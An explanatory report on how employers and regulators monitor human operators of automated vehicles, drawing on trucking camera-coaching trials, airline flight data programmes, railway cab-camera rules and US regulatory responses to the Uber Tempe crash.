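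None of the seven companies reports filming its remote workers' faces or reviewing recordings for signs of inattention. Tesla mentions software that detects distraction but does not explain how it works. Otherwise the companies rely mainly on breaks, limits on personal devices and nearby supervisors, who can see workers in an office more easily than drivers spread across a city. Work schedules differ widely. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora assigns 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks.

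In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the industry, Markey (2026) accepts that remote workers may be an important safeguard. He had asked the companies how they audit these workers, but none of his report's five main findings covers their answers. His planned legislation would set standards for remote workers' location, qualifications and network delay, and would require companies to report more. The standards for location and delay would probably not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because the worker was already in the United States and the car was standing still.

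## Truck fleets: trials of cameras with and without coaching

Robotaxi companies log their remote workers' answers but have published nothing on whether checking those logs makes the workers more careful. There is better evidence from trucking, where many fleets film their drivers. Researchers have compared drivers who were only filmed with drivers whose managers also reviewed the recordings with them. In the best-controlled trial, risky driving fell more when drivers were coached from the video than when they had only cameras and warning lights. Other trials suggest that alerts without coaching can also work, at least against speeding and drowsiness.

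### How an event recorder works

An event recorder is a small unit on the windscreen with one camera facing the road, another facing the driver, and accelerometers that measure how sharply the truck brakes, turns or speeds up. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) describes how a jolt detected by one such product, sold by DriveCam, led to a coaching conversation with the driver.

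1. The truck brakes, swerves or bumps with a force above a threshold, such as half the force of gravity. In braking, that means losing about 11 mph every second.
2. The recorder saves the 8 seconds of video before the trigger and the 4 seconds after it, and sends the clip to the vendor over the mobile network.
3. An analyst with five weeks' training discards false triggers, such as potholes, and codes what the driver was doing in the rest.
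4. Software turns the codes into a score. A near-crash by an unbelted driver who was talking on a phone scored 11, the maximum.
5. The clip reaches the manager a day or two after the event. The vendor usually marks clips that score 5 or more for coaching.
6. The manager shows the driver the clip, identifies what led to the event, discusses how to avoid another and logs the session.

Event-triggered review greatly reduces the amount of video to watch. Over 13 weeks, 36 drivers at one carrier covered 1.17 million miles, and their recorders produced 141 valid clips of 12 seconds each, about 28 minutes of video in total.

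### Lights alone, and lights with coaching

Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, followed 625 drivers and 315 vehicles at 20 sites across two companies from April 2012 to July 2014. Most of the team worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency. One company's technicians drove pickup trucks to oil and gas sites, and the other's drivers delivered goods to convenience stores. The researchers assigned the oil and gas sites to groups at random, but not the delivery sites.

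Every vehicle had an event recorder with both cameras throughout the trial. After a baseline period, the first group of sites got a light in the cab that flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. Later, these drivers got the light plus coaching from their managers, who showed them clips of their own driving. The second group had the same two treatments in the opposite order. The third group, the controls, had neither. In the last period, the researchers withdrew both treatments. All sites, including the controls, displayed a weekly graph of the site's overall safety record without naming anyone.

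To measure the results, the researchers set a second, more sensitive trigger and kept it constant. They randomly selected one of the 30-second clips it produced per vehicle per day. The vendor's observers checked each clip for about 60 behaviours and rated it from 0 to 4. The main outcome was the share of clips rated 3 or 4, which might show texting, driving the wrong way or several lesser faults at once. The analysis used 59,718 clips. It excluded collisions because the vendor declined to rate them, citing liability concerns.

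| Period | Share of clips with risky driving, treated sites | Control sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights only, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Lights and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| After both ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

(The control figure of 9.8 percent covers both middle periods together. The lights-only figure comes from the first group alone.)

Bell and colleagues compared these changes using odds, meaning the number of clips with risky driving divided by the number without. They estimated that lights with coaching cut the odds by 48 percent relative to the control group (95 percent confidence interval, 18 to 67 percent). The estimated cut for lights alone was 14 percent, but the interval ran from a 49 percent cut to a 43 percent increase. Adding coaching cut the odds by 39 percent relative to lights alone.

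The raw counts suggest a smaller benefit than the published model's estimate of a 48 percent reduction in the odds of a risky clip. The share of risky clips fell by 43 percent with coaching, but it also fell by 22 percent at the control sites. Allowing for that decline, the pooled counts imply that coaching cut the odds by about 28 percent. The model weighs the groups, and repeated clips from the same vehicle, differently from simple pooling, which may explain part of the gap. Both estimates favour coaching, but a claim that it halves risky driving is probably too strong.

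The control sites resembled Uber's arrangement in Tempe, with cameras running and nobody discussing the footage with the driver. Risky driving at the control sites still fell by about a fifth, perhaps because of the weekly graphs, the drivers' awareness of the cameras or chance. Since every site had cameras, the trial cannot separate these explanations. It also did not test coaching without lights.

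The warning lights responded only to harsh manoeuvres, whereas managers who coached drivers could also raise phone use or a missing seat belt visible in the clip. Managers received no summary of the light warnings, so they did not question drivers who ignored a red warning light. Bell and colleagues suggest that lights might do better if the outcome measured only manoeuvres.

The improvement in overall risky driving lasted for the rest of the trial, about three months according to NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*. The evidence on seat belts is less clear. The share of clips showing someone unbelted fell from 21 percent to 14 percent with coaching and stayed near 15 percent afterwards. By then the difference from the control group was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the control group's figure had risen from 31 percent to 40 and then fallen to 25. Three months is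 also too short to show a permanent change of habit, especially when the cameras were still in the cab and drivers could expect coaching to resume.

### Two carriers, before and after

A simpler design compares the same drivers before and after a programme begins. *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors* (Hickman and Hanowski, 2011) reports such a trial at two carriers, which each fitted recorders to 50 trucks. For the first four weeks, the recorders saved clips that managers could not see. For the next 13 weeks, the recorders also flashed a light at each event, and managers could watch the clips and coach drivers. Hickman and Hanowski's report for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration gives a fuller account.

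At Carrier A, a long-haul company, safety-related events fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, or 38 percent (the report's summary also gives 37). At Carrier B, which made local deliveries, they fell from 4.0 to 1.9, or 52 percent. The published p-values, 0.046 and 0.03, match one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, putting both above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

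The larger weakness is the lack of a control group, which means that any improvement due to better weather or different routes during the 17 weeks was credited to the programme. In the NIOSH trial, the reduction was 43 percent at coached sites and about half that at sites without coaching. Anyone who looked only at the coached sites would have credited coaching with the full 43 percent.

Carrier B had the bigger reduction but hardly followed the coaching procedure. Only one of the 14 drivers there who returned a questionnaire after a coaching session said the manager had shown them the video, compared with eight of ten at Carrier A. Feedback at Carrier B was usually a message to all the drivers in the programme, such as a reminder to obey the seat-belt policy. This might mean that drivers behave better simply because they know someone is watching.

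Blocked cameras may also explain some of Carrier B's reduction. Drivers there covered the camera facing them in 2 events during the baseline and 276 during the programme. With the lens covered, analysts could still see the truck following another too closely, but not a phone or an unfastened belt. Unbelted drivers appeared in 49 of the 65 baseline events and 31 of the 117 later ones. Without the unbelted events, the rate rose from 1.0 to 1.4 per 10,000 miles. Carrier B's entire reduction therefore came from seat belts, which managers had sent messages about and which a covered camera cannot record. Some drivers probably did start buckling up, but others may have just covered the camera. At Carrier A, the rate without unbelted events fell from 1.3 to 0.9, so its improvement went beyond seat belts.

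Hickman and Hanowski also split Carrier A's drivers by whether a manager had shown them a clip. Events fell by 42 percent among the 13 who had seen one and by 34 percent among the other 23. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but the two reductions are too similar to show that seeing a clip helped. Severe events fell by 75 percent among the coached drivers, but they had started with about ten times the others' rate, and a group that has had an unusually bad month is likely to improve even without coaching.

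### How often managers coach

Each week in the NIOSH trial, managers were supposed to meet every driver who had a severe clip that week. Of the 292 drivers with at least one severe clip, 258 (88 percent) had at least one coaching session. Fourteen of the 15 sites coached at least 80 percent, and the other coached 52 percent.

This measure is generous, because a driver with severe clips in ten different weeks counts as coached after a single session. Conditions were also favourable. The managers had training, a website that flagged the worst clips and regular conference calls with the vendor, and researchers were counting their sessions. A company without these would probably do worse. The logs also give little information about the quality of the coaching, since managers and drivers met in private and nobody recorded what they said.

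The meetings took little time. Carrier A's managers held 32 sessions of about ten minutes each in 13 weeks, or less than half an hour a week for all of them combined. Managers at the two carriers still rated the work moderately time-consuming. They also had to choose clips, wait for slow downloads at busy times and find a time to meet drivers who were usually on the road.

Coaching sessions took place on average 5.8 days after the event at Carrier A and 10.1 days after it at Carrier B. That difference may matter, because coaching worked better within a week of the event in a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, Hickman and Hanowski's employer. The study covered seven fleets, 354 drivers and 3.8 million miles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022). Driving became safer in most but not all cases, and severe events fell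 by 64 percent in one fleet.

The relationship between managers and drivers probably also matters. Carrier A's managers had been with the company for almost 19 years on average, and its drivers were willing to give the cameras a chance. Carrier B's managers had been there for about two years, and its drivers were suspicious from the start. *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, from the University of Arkansas's Walton College of Business, describes research suggesting that results depend less on the technology than on how managers use it in training and conversation.

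### When an alert is enough

Later evidence for coaching is more mixed. Two haulage companies, with 263 and 269 heavy goods vehicles, installed cameras, but only one coached its drivers. Compared with the same seasons beforehand, speeding incidents fell by 34 percent at the company that coached and 28 percent at the one that did not. Harsh braking fell by 17 percent with coaching and 5 percent without. Drivers can stop speeding as soon as they think someone may notice, but braking more smoothly takes anticipation, which a manager can help them learn. However, with only one company in each condition, any other difference between them could have produced these results.

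A monitor without a camera also reduced violations quickly. *Effects of a Non-video Onboard Monitoring System on Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers' Speeding Activity and Seatbelt Use* (Krum, Bowman and Soccolich, 2016) found that speeding violations fell by 37 percent and seat-belt violations by 56 percent in the first two weeks. Two weeks is too short to tell whether drivers will later ignore the device or learn to get around it. Bell and colleagues mention an earlier study of ambulance crews, who may have fastened their belts behind their backs to get around a sensor.

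Virginia Tech also tested a system on oilfield workers. Speeding fell by 60 percent and aggressive driving by 50 percent, according to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020). Andrew Miller, one of the researchers, said that monitoring was not necessarily effective without "some sort of accountability". But the reported reductions came after drivers had both learned of the monitor and received coaching, so we cannot tell from them how much each contributed.

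The results most relevant to automated driving come from a freight company in Australia that used cameras to track truck drivers' eyelids between 2011 and 2015. At first the system only recorded. Then it began to sound an alarm and vibrate the seat when it detected fatigue. In the third stage, the vendor's staff, who checked a three-second clip of each event around the clock, also notified the company. The company could then speak to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement. Fatigue events fell from 56 per 1,000 hours of driving to 18 with the alarm, and to 1.3 when the company was also notified.

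After adjustment, the alarm alone was associated with a 66 percent reduction, and the alarm and phone calls together with a 94 percent reduction. Unlike the lights in the NIOSH trial, the alarm responded to the same behaviour that researchers were counting. The phone calls should not get all the credit for the further reduction, because the stages followed one another without a control group and the company already had an active fatigue programme. Lenné, a co-author of the analysis, also works for the vendor, Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring systems and had a stake in the result. Still, the arrangement closely resembles Waymo's 2022 framework, for which no comparable figures exist.

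### Cameras that score and coach automatically

Software now does much of the analyst's work. IEEE Spectrum describes dashboard cameras from Samsara, Motive and Nauto that use machine learning to recognise subtle signs of drowsiness and tell the driver to take a break. Samsara's cameras monitor more than 50 behaviours, including close following and phone use, and upload a log of them, according to FreightWaves' *Samsara unveils AI-powered Coach, promising to radically reduce truck accidents*. In 2026 Samsara launched an AI coach to give drivers personalised guidance.

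Automatic detection works without a jolt, so the camera can catch a driver who is texting on a straight, empty road. Automatic coaching could also reach the drivers whom busy managers miss, but drivers may not take a machine's advice as seriously as a conversation with the person who assigns their work. If accountability is what changes behaviour, as Miller believes, software that delivers every coaching session may still achieve less than a manager who holds most of them.

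The published figures don't show whether coaching reduces crashes more than cameras alone. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reports Samsara's claim that large fleets using its full package, including alerts and coaching, cut their crash rate by 73 percent over 30 months, compared with 37 percent for its large customers overall. Fleets that buy the full package may also train drivers better and dismiss the worst ones, which could explain some of the difference. Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching* describes a carrier that judges its AI cameras by comparing its accidents in the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Like Samsara's figures, this is a before-and-after comparison.

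An automatic score also depends on how reliably the camera detects unsafe driving. In *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023), a driver on a closed track deliberately used a phone, texted, followed too closely, drove without a seat belt and rolled through stops. With the Samsara and Lytx cameras, the most common result for nearly every task was no alert, either in the cab or on the manager's dashboard. Motive's camera usually gave an alert. It was 7 times as likely as the Lytx camera to react to texting in the lap, and 3.5 times as likely as Samsara's.

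Motive paid for the tests, which used a single driver. Samsara's seat-belt alert was not properly enabled, and Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert for all customers. The researchers did not examine false alerts in depth, so a camera that gave too many could still have done well. All three makers may have improved their software since the tests in spring 2023. Even so, a manager would have been wrong to treat a clean score from one of these cameras as proof of safe driving. Uber made a similar mistake about operators whom no colleague had reported.

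### What applies to people who watch automated driving

Truck drivers control their vehicles, so when their attention lapses they may brake late or swerve, which the accelerometer detects. When automated driving is on, the accelerometer measures the software's driving instead. In Tempe, a recorder triggered by force would probably not have flagged the Uber operator's long looks down until the car hit the pedestrian.

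Such a trigger could even select the wrong people. It records an attentive operator who brakes hard to correct the software, but not a colleague who misses the same error and happens to avoid a crash. A manager who coached from those clips alone would question the operators who had done their job. To find inattention, the company has to trigger recording on signs such as eyelid closure, a visible phone or gaze (with the gaps that Ford's thresholds left), or sample clips at random times.

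Coaching itself should transfer better, since a manager can discuss a clip of an operator holding a phone just as well as one of a truck driver doing so. After the crash, Uber called its gaze cameras a coaching tool, but it published no results. In the truck trials, managers mostly corrected behaviour that drivers could choose to change, such as not wearing a belt or following too closely. An operator can likewise choose to leave a phone in a locker. But staying alert through hours in which nothing happens is only partly a choice, and the Australian company's breaks and replacement drivers are a better model for that than more coaching.

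## Airlines and railways: routine review of recorded crew behaviour

Most truck fleets review a recording only after a jolt or an alert. Many airlines analyse data from every flight and have agreed with their pilots how managers may use the results. American railways have cameras in thousands of cabs, but unions, employers and officials disagree about how much managers should use the footage when there has been no accident.

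### How flight data monitoring works

An airliner's computers record its speed, height, engine power, control positions and much else throughout a flight. A crash-protected recorder keeps one copy for accident investigators. A quick access recorder saves another to a removable card or sends it to the airline after landing, so staff can study flights that ended safely.

Software compares data from each flight with limits the airline has set. If an aircraft comes in to land too fast, for example, the program logs an event and grades it by how far the crew exceeded the limit. Analysts discard events that come from faulty sensors and look for patterns in the rest, such as an airport where many crews arrive too high. The airline might then change its training, or ask air traffic control to change a procedure. Because the software checks every flight, the analysts can also calculate how common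 each problem is.

The analysts typically work apart from the managers who assign and discipline pilots, and they see flight data without the crew's names. Only a gatekeeper, usually a pilot whom the union trusts, can link a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper may phone the crew to ask what happened, since the data can show that an aircraft was too fast but not that a controller had asked the pilots to hurry. Agreements with unions limit how far airlines can punish pilots for what the data reveals.

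In the United States these programmes are called flight operational quality assurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets airlines decide whether to have one. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) explains that airlines share combined data with the agency, without identifying details, so that it can follow national trends. In return, according to the Department of Transportation, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. European rules, by contrast, require a non-punitive programme for airliners heavier than 27 tonnes.

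With the exception for deliberate acts, a company that copied this arrangement for people who supervise automated cars could promise not to punish an operator whose gaze drifts after two hours, and still dismiss one who streams a television show. But it would have to define deliberate acts in advance, because operators won't trust a promise that managers can reinterpret after seeing the video.

Flight data also leaves out much of what the crew does. It records how pilots operate the aircraft, but airliners generally have no camera pointing at the crew, so the data would not show a pilot reading a novel while the autopilot is flying.

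It is hard to say how much these programmes have reduced accidents, because airlines adopted them while improving their aircraft, training and warning systems. Monitoring a problem does not guarantee that it goes away. Most airlines tell crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed and height by a certain point. Yet crews continued 97 percent of the approaches that did not meet these criteria, according to airline monitoring data published in 2011 and cited in the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

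### Bedford: nine months of data that nobody read

That report concerns a company that had a recorder but no monitoring programme. At about 9:40 p.m. on 31 May 2014, the pilots of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with the gust lock on. The lock holds the rudder, elevator and ailerons still to protect them from wind while the aircraft is parked. The checklists required the pilots to release it before starting the engines and afterwards to check that the controls moved freely, which would have revealed the mistake, but they did neither. A mechanical stop should have prevented them from moving the throttle levers far enough to take off, but it let the levers move three to four times as far as Gulfstream intended.

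The jet was moving at about 129 knots when the captain realised that the lock was on. The crew could still have stopped on the paved surface if they had braked and cut the power within about 11 seconds, but they took 14 seconds to do both. The jet ran into a ravine and caught fire, and all seven people on board died.

The jet's quick access recorder held 303 hours of data from 176 take-offs over nine months, including the last, all flown by the same two pilots. Investigators searched the data for movements of each control from one stop to the other. They found that the crew had made a complete check before only two take-offs and a partial check before 16. (The NTSB says the crew omitted complete checks before 98 percent of the previous 175 take-offs, though these counts imply nearly 99.) Anyone who knew what to look for and picked one earlier flight at random would almost certainly have found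 no complete check.

Nobody at SK Travel, which employed the crew, had the job of reviewing recorded flights. The company had one aircraft and three staff, the two pilots and a flight attendant. One of the two pilots was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures. A visiting pilot might have objected to the missing checks, but the company had not used one for more than a year before the crash.

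Outside auditors missed the problem too. In 2012 the company passed an audit at the second level of an industry standard, which was supposed to show that its safety management system worked. No flights took place during the audit, so the auditor relied on annual simulator tests as evidence that the captain used checklists properly. The NTSB acknowledged that even an auditor in the cockpit might not have found out how often the crew ignored procedures. Pilots may well be more careful when an auditor is watching, whereas the memory card held data from ordinary flights.

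The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist, and its owners warned in a letter that wilful disregard of procedures could lead to dismissal. The warning had little effect because one of the people breaking the rules was in charge of enforcing them.

Investigators could not interview the pilots, but thought that "procedural drift" had probably played a role. A crew that repeats a check for years without finding anything wrong may start to see it as pointless, and eventually skipping it becomes normal. Large airlines have some protection against this because they keep pairing pilots with different colleagues, who expect them to follow standard procedure, but the two Bedford pilots almost always flew with each other.

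### Searching other operators' data

The NTSB could not find figures on how often other business crews skipped the check. It asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body for companies that use their own aircraft, to search data that some operators were already collecting. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015.

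The analysts first turned a written procedure into a test that software could apply. For each control, they calculated how far it had to move to count as full travel, allowing for sensor error and for differences in how mechanics had set it up. They then sorted the flights by whether the crew had checked all, some or none of the required controls.

| | Complete check | Partial check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
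| Bedford jet, 176 take-offs | 1.1% | 9.1% | 89.8% |
| Other business aircraft, 143,756 flights | 82.3% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The Bedford crew were extreme, but other crews left out some or all of the check on more than one flight in six. The published totals do not show whether many pilots skipped it now and then or a few skipped it nearly every time. An operator would need to know this before deciding whether to talk to a few pilots or to improve the training or clarify the procedure for everyone. Manufacturers also describe the check differently, which may explain some of the partial checks.

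All of this data came from operators that already had monitoring programmes. These operators had recorded more than 25,000 incomplete checks, yet the NTSB had found no figures on how common such checks were, so it seems likely that few had set their software to detect them. Even software that analyses every flight finds only the problems that someone has defined. According to NBAA, only 1 percent of business operators had a programme, and those that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest.

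Publicity about the crash made little lasting difference. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80 percent before the crash and 1.47 percent after the preliminary report came out in June 2014. Some of that fall may predate the crash, because the worst month was January 2013. By the end of 2015 the rate was back at about 2 percent. The overall rate of incomplete checks was 17.66 percent up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58 percent in the three months after it. These figures give little reason to rely on pilots learning from other people's accidents. They do not show that individual feedback fails, because a report to a whole industry is a much weaker intervention than a phone call to the crew concerned.

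### Chatsworth and the call for cameras

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal near Chatsworth, California, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The impact drove the Metrolink locomotive about 52 feet into the first passenger coach, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*. Twenty-five people died and more than 100 were injured.

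The NTSB (2010) concluded that the engineer, as Americans call a train driver, had failed to respond to the signal because he was texting. He had enough time to see it. He kept working the train's controls as he approached, but in a letter about the crash the NTSB described these tasks as long-practised and ingrained. A record of the controls alone could therefore have made him seem alert.

Metrolink banned engineers from having a phone switched on in the cab. The Los Angeles Times' *NTSB blames engineer for 2008 Metrolink crash, urges railroads to install cameras* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found field inspections and other ways of enforcing such bans inadequate. The conductor of the freight train in the crash had also been texting improperly. Deborah Hersman, then the Board's chair, said that with cameras "management cannot turn a blind eye to bad actors".

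The Board recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, require audio and image recorders in all cabs. It also recommended requiring railways to review the recordings regularly, with limits on public release, to verify that crews were following essential safety rules. Hersman's argument depends on this regular review, because managers can ignore footage as easily as anything else. Uber's managers in Tempe had cameras but rarely looked at the recordings. Recordings that nobody opens until after a crash may help to prevent a later one, but they will not stop an engineer who has already found that he can text without consequences.

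### What the 2023 rule requires

Metrolink was already installing cameras that faced its engineers when the NTSB reported on the Chatsworth collision, according to Metrolink's *NTSB Concludes "Egregious" Behavior of Connex Engineer is Cause of Chatsworth Collision* (2010). A national rule did not appear until October 2023, after an advisory committee failed to reach a consensus and Congress ordered cameras for passenger trains in 2015.

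The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023) requires intercity and commuter railways to fit their lead locomotives with cameras facing the track and the crew by 12 October 2027. The cameras must run whenever the train is moving and cover every part of the cab where crew members usually sit or stand, except the toilet. The system must keep at least the latest 12 hours of recordings. Anyone who wilfully disables it risks a fine and disqualification from safety-sensitive work. The agency had seen a recording from a freight train whose engineer had covered the cameras facing him but apparently did not know about another near the back wall. That camera filmed him while he appeared to be playing a game on an electronic device as the train was moving.

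The rule does not require railways to review crew behaviour on the recordings. It allows them to use the recordings to investigate accidents and violations, or to test whether employees follow the rules. Railways must carry out such tests, but can do them without video. The only footage they must download routinely is a sample at each locomotive's annual test, to confirm that the recording system works.

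A railway that uses video for tests must select employees at random, by neutral criteria that leave managers no discretion, and finish each test within 72 hours of the end of the shift. In practice it may have less time, because a locomotive that goes straight back to work could record over the shift's footage after another 12 hours of running, unless the railway has downloaded the footage or bought more storage.

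The agency's case for the rule depends on supervisors reviewing the recordings, which the rule does not require. The agency estimated a net cost of roughly $40 million to $92 million over ten years, depending on its assumptions, but could not find a reliable estimate of how well cameras work. It expected the safety benefit to come mainly from changes in crews' behaviour, and argued that railways can deter unsafe acts if crews realise that supervisors may observe them on a "frequent, but random, basis". A railway would still comply if its supervisors never looked at the recordings, but its crews would probably learn that nobody was checking.

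The rule does not apply to freight trains, except when a freight locomotive is in regular passenger service. Even without a requirement, large freight railways expected to have about 20,500 inward-facing cameras in the near future, but the agency estimated that only about 1 percent of small railways had any. On the day the rule came out, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy criticised it in *FRA's Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023) for excluding freight and for not requiring audio recorders.

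### The dispute over watching crews

The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the engineers' union, told the agency that railways had historically used tests as an indirect way to discipline people. It predicted that crews under constant surveillance would worry about performing for the camera before reacting to what was happening around them. SMART, another rail union, feared that a vindictive supervisor could track an employee he disliked, such as a union representative.

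Airline data suggests that selective discipline is a real danger. Crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49 percent of the more than 20,000 flights audited between 1996 and 2013, according to figures the NTSB cites in its Bedford report. If railway crews are similar, a manager who can choose whose video to watch will find something to punish in almost anybody's work.

Random selection deals with much of this problem because a manager cannot use a random test to single out a critic. The 72-hour limit also prevents searches through weeks of old footage. Both unions welcomed random selection, although the engineers' union still opposed any use of video for tests. Airlines address the same fear by hiding pilots' names and limiting punishment, whereas the railway rule lets managers identify and discipline the people they test and restricts only how they choose them. Random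 tests also produce a meaningful rate of violations, which Uber could not calculate from its checks in Tempe.

However, a railway may also open recordings to investigate a violation of its own operating rules, and the requirement for random selection does not cover those investigations. Congress banned the use of recordings for retaliation, and SMART interpreted this as ruling out punishment for violations that the cameras uncovered. The Federal Railroad Administration disagreed, since one purpose of the cameras is to catch dangerous violations such as phone use. This seems right, because a railway would have little reason to review recordings if it could never act on them. But employees then have to rely on the agency to distinguish retaliation from ordinary discipline.

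Freight crews have weaker protection, although freight railways have most of the cameras. The unions opposed requiring freight railways to install cameras, but wanted the same safeguards wherever a company installed them voluntarily. The agency refused to extend the safeguards to freight crews. It said it expected freight railways to follow similar principles, and that it could reject a railway's testing programme if the railway used cameras to retaliate against employees.

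The law on privacy mostly favours employers. The agency cites a Supreme Court ruling for its view that crews have no expectation of privacy in a cab, apart from the toilet. A vehicle operator in a company's test car is in a similar position, and has a much weaker claim to privacy than a family in its own car. But an employer can act within its rights and still lose its employees' trust. The unions did get some of what they wanted. The agency decided against requiring audio recorders, which the unions feared would capture private conversations. Neither the agency nor the NTSB may publish cab recordings from accidents they investigate, although a railway might have to disclose them in a lawsuit.

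Recordings can also help rule out particular crew behaviour as the cause of a crash. After an Amtrak train derailed in DuPont, Washington, in 2017, video and audio from the cab helped the NTSB establish that neither phone use nor the crew's brief conversations had caused the crash.

The engineers' union also warned that cameras could undermine a federal scheme in which employees report near misses confidentially, without fear of reprisal. If a railway can find violations on video, it may lose interest in these reports, remove the people it catches and leave the underlying hazard in place. The agency replied that it knew of no evidence that cameras had harmed the scheme. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agency had no good measure of the cameras' benefits either. Video often doesn't show why something went wrong. An employee can explain this in a report, as a flight crew can when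 an airline's gatekeeper phones them.

The American Public Transportation Association, the trade body for passenger railways, also objected, and wanted each railway to decide how to monitor its crews. It called random selection an unnecessary cost and the 72-hour limit impractical, and warned that such burdens might discourage railways from using video in tests. The agency did not expect railways to stop using video altogether. If the association is right, though, rules meant to make review fair could make it less common, because a railway can avoid them by not reviewing its recordings. The association also opposed live monitoring, which would need more staff, though the COASTER commuter line in California can already watch its cabs live when trains are within range of its wireless network.

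Cameras may also matter less on passenger trains than they did in 2008. The NTSB listed the lack of positive train control, which would have stopped the Metrolink train before the red signal, as a contributing factor at Chatsworth. Passenger railways have since installed it on their main lines, and the Federal Railroad Administration noted that it could have prevented nearly all of the accidents that led to the Board's recommendations on cab recorders. An engineer who misses a signal is now usually backed up by an automatic system. In a test car, the operator must catch the automatic system's mistakes, so a company has less excuse for not reviewing the video.

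## What standards and regulators require of companies

The American railway rule requires cameras in the cab but does not require managers to review the footage. No US federal regulation requires companies that test automated vehicles to film their operators or review the recordings. California comes closest, because a company there must describe its safety management system before it gets a testing permit. Under European law, private cars must warn distracted drivers, but the law restricts the data a car may keep about them.

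### The recommendations after Tempe

The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot issue regulations, so its findings on Uber had no force until others acted on them. NTSB (2019) made six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators and Uber. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* lists four as still open on 21 April 2026.

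| Addressee | What the Board wanted | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require every company that tests on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments continually, including whether operators' engagement is adequately monitored | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattentiveness | Open, awaiting response |
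| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| Motor vehicle administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both of the measures proposed to Arizona | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish implementing a safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

The two closures are weak evidence that practice changed. The administrators' association only had to inform and encourage the states, so it could comply without any state changing its rules. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber after another developer had bought the division, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

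NHTSA (2020) declined to make the self-assessments mandatory. It wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more consensus. It asked the Board to classify this response as acceptable, but the Board did not.

NHTSA's voluntary guidance has twelve safety elements, and the one on human-machine interfaces covers driver monitoring. Sumwalt (2019) told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the guidance only asks companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate to incorporate driver engagement monitoring". A company could therefore follow it by considering monitoring and deciding against it. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported in 2020 that 23 of the 66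 companies with California testing permits had submitted a safety assessment under the guidance. Ensar Becic, a project manager at the NTSB, said that some assessments were detailed and technical and others were "marketing brochures".

A mandatory assessment probably would not have exposed the problem in Tempe by itself. Uber could have written in 2017 that it filmed every operator, banned phones and had managers check randomly chosen videos for compliance, all of which would have matched what it later told investigators. To learn that managers rarely opened the videos, NHTSA would have had to ask how many checks they had made, and Uber kept no such count. The Board's phrase "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement" allows that question but doesn't require anyone to ask it.

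The split between federal and state regulation widens the gap. NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but in a test car the software and the operator share the driving, so each regulator can regard the operator's supervision as partly the other's responsibility. When Sumwalt testified, 29 states, including Arizona, had rules on testing automated driving systems, and 21 had none.

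In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed an oversight programme that companies could choose to join. TTD, a federation of transport unions, objected that a voluntary programme "essentially asks manufacturers to self-regulate", but wanted NHTSA to keep the proposal's conditions on operational control.

### Voluntary standards for test drivers

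Industry and standards bodies have written guidance specifically for people who supervise automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers affiliated with SAE, published a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers in November 2019, the month the NTSB adopted its Tempe report. SAE's J3018 gives safety guidance for road tests of prototypes. In Britain, PAS 1884 covers the role of safety operators in trials.

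The British government's code of practice on automated vehicle trials recommends that companies record enough data to establish whether a person or the system was in control when an incident happened. This data is valuable to investigators, but knowing that the system was driving does not tell them whether the operator was watching the road.

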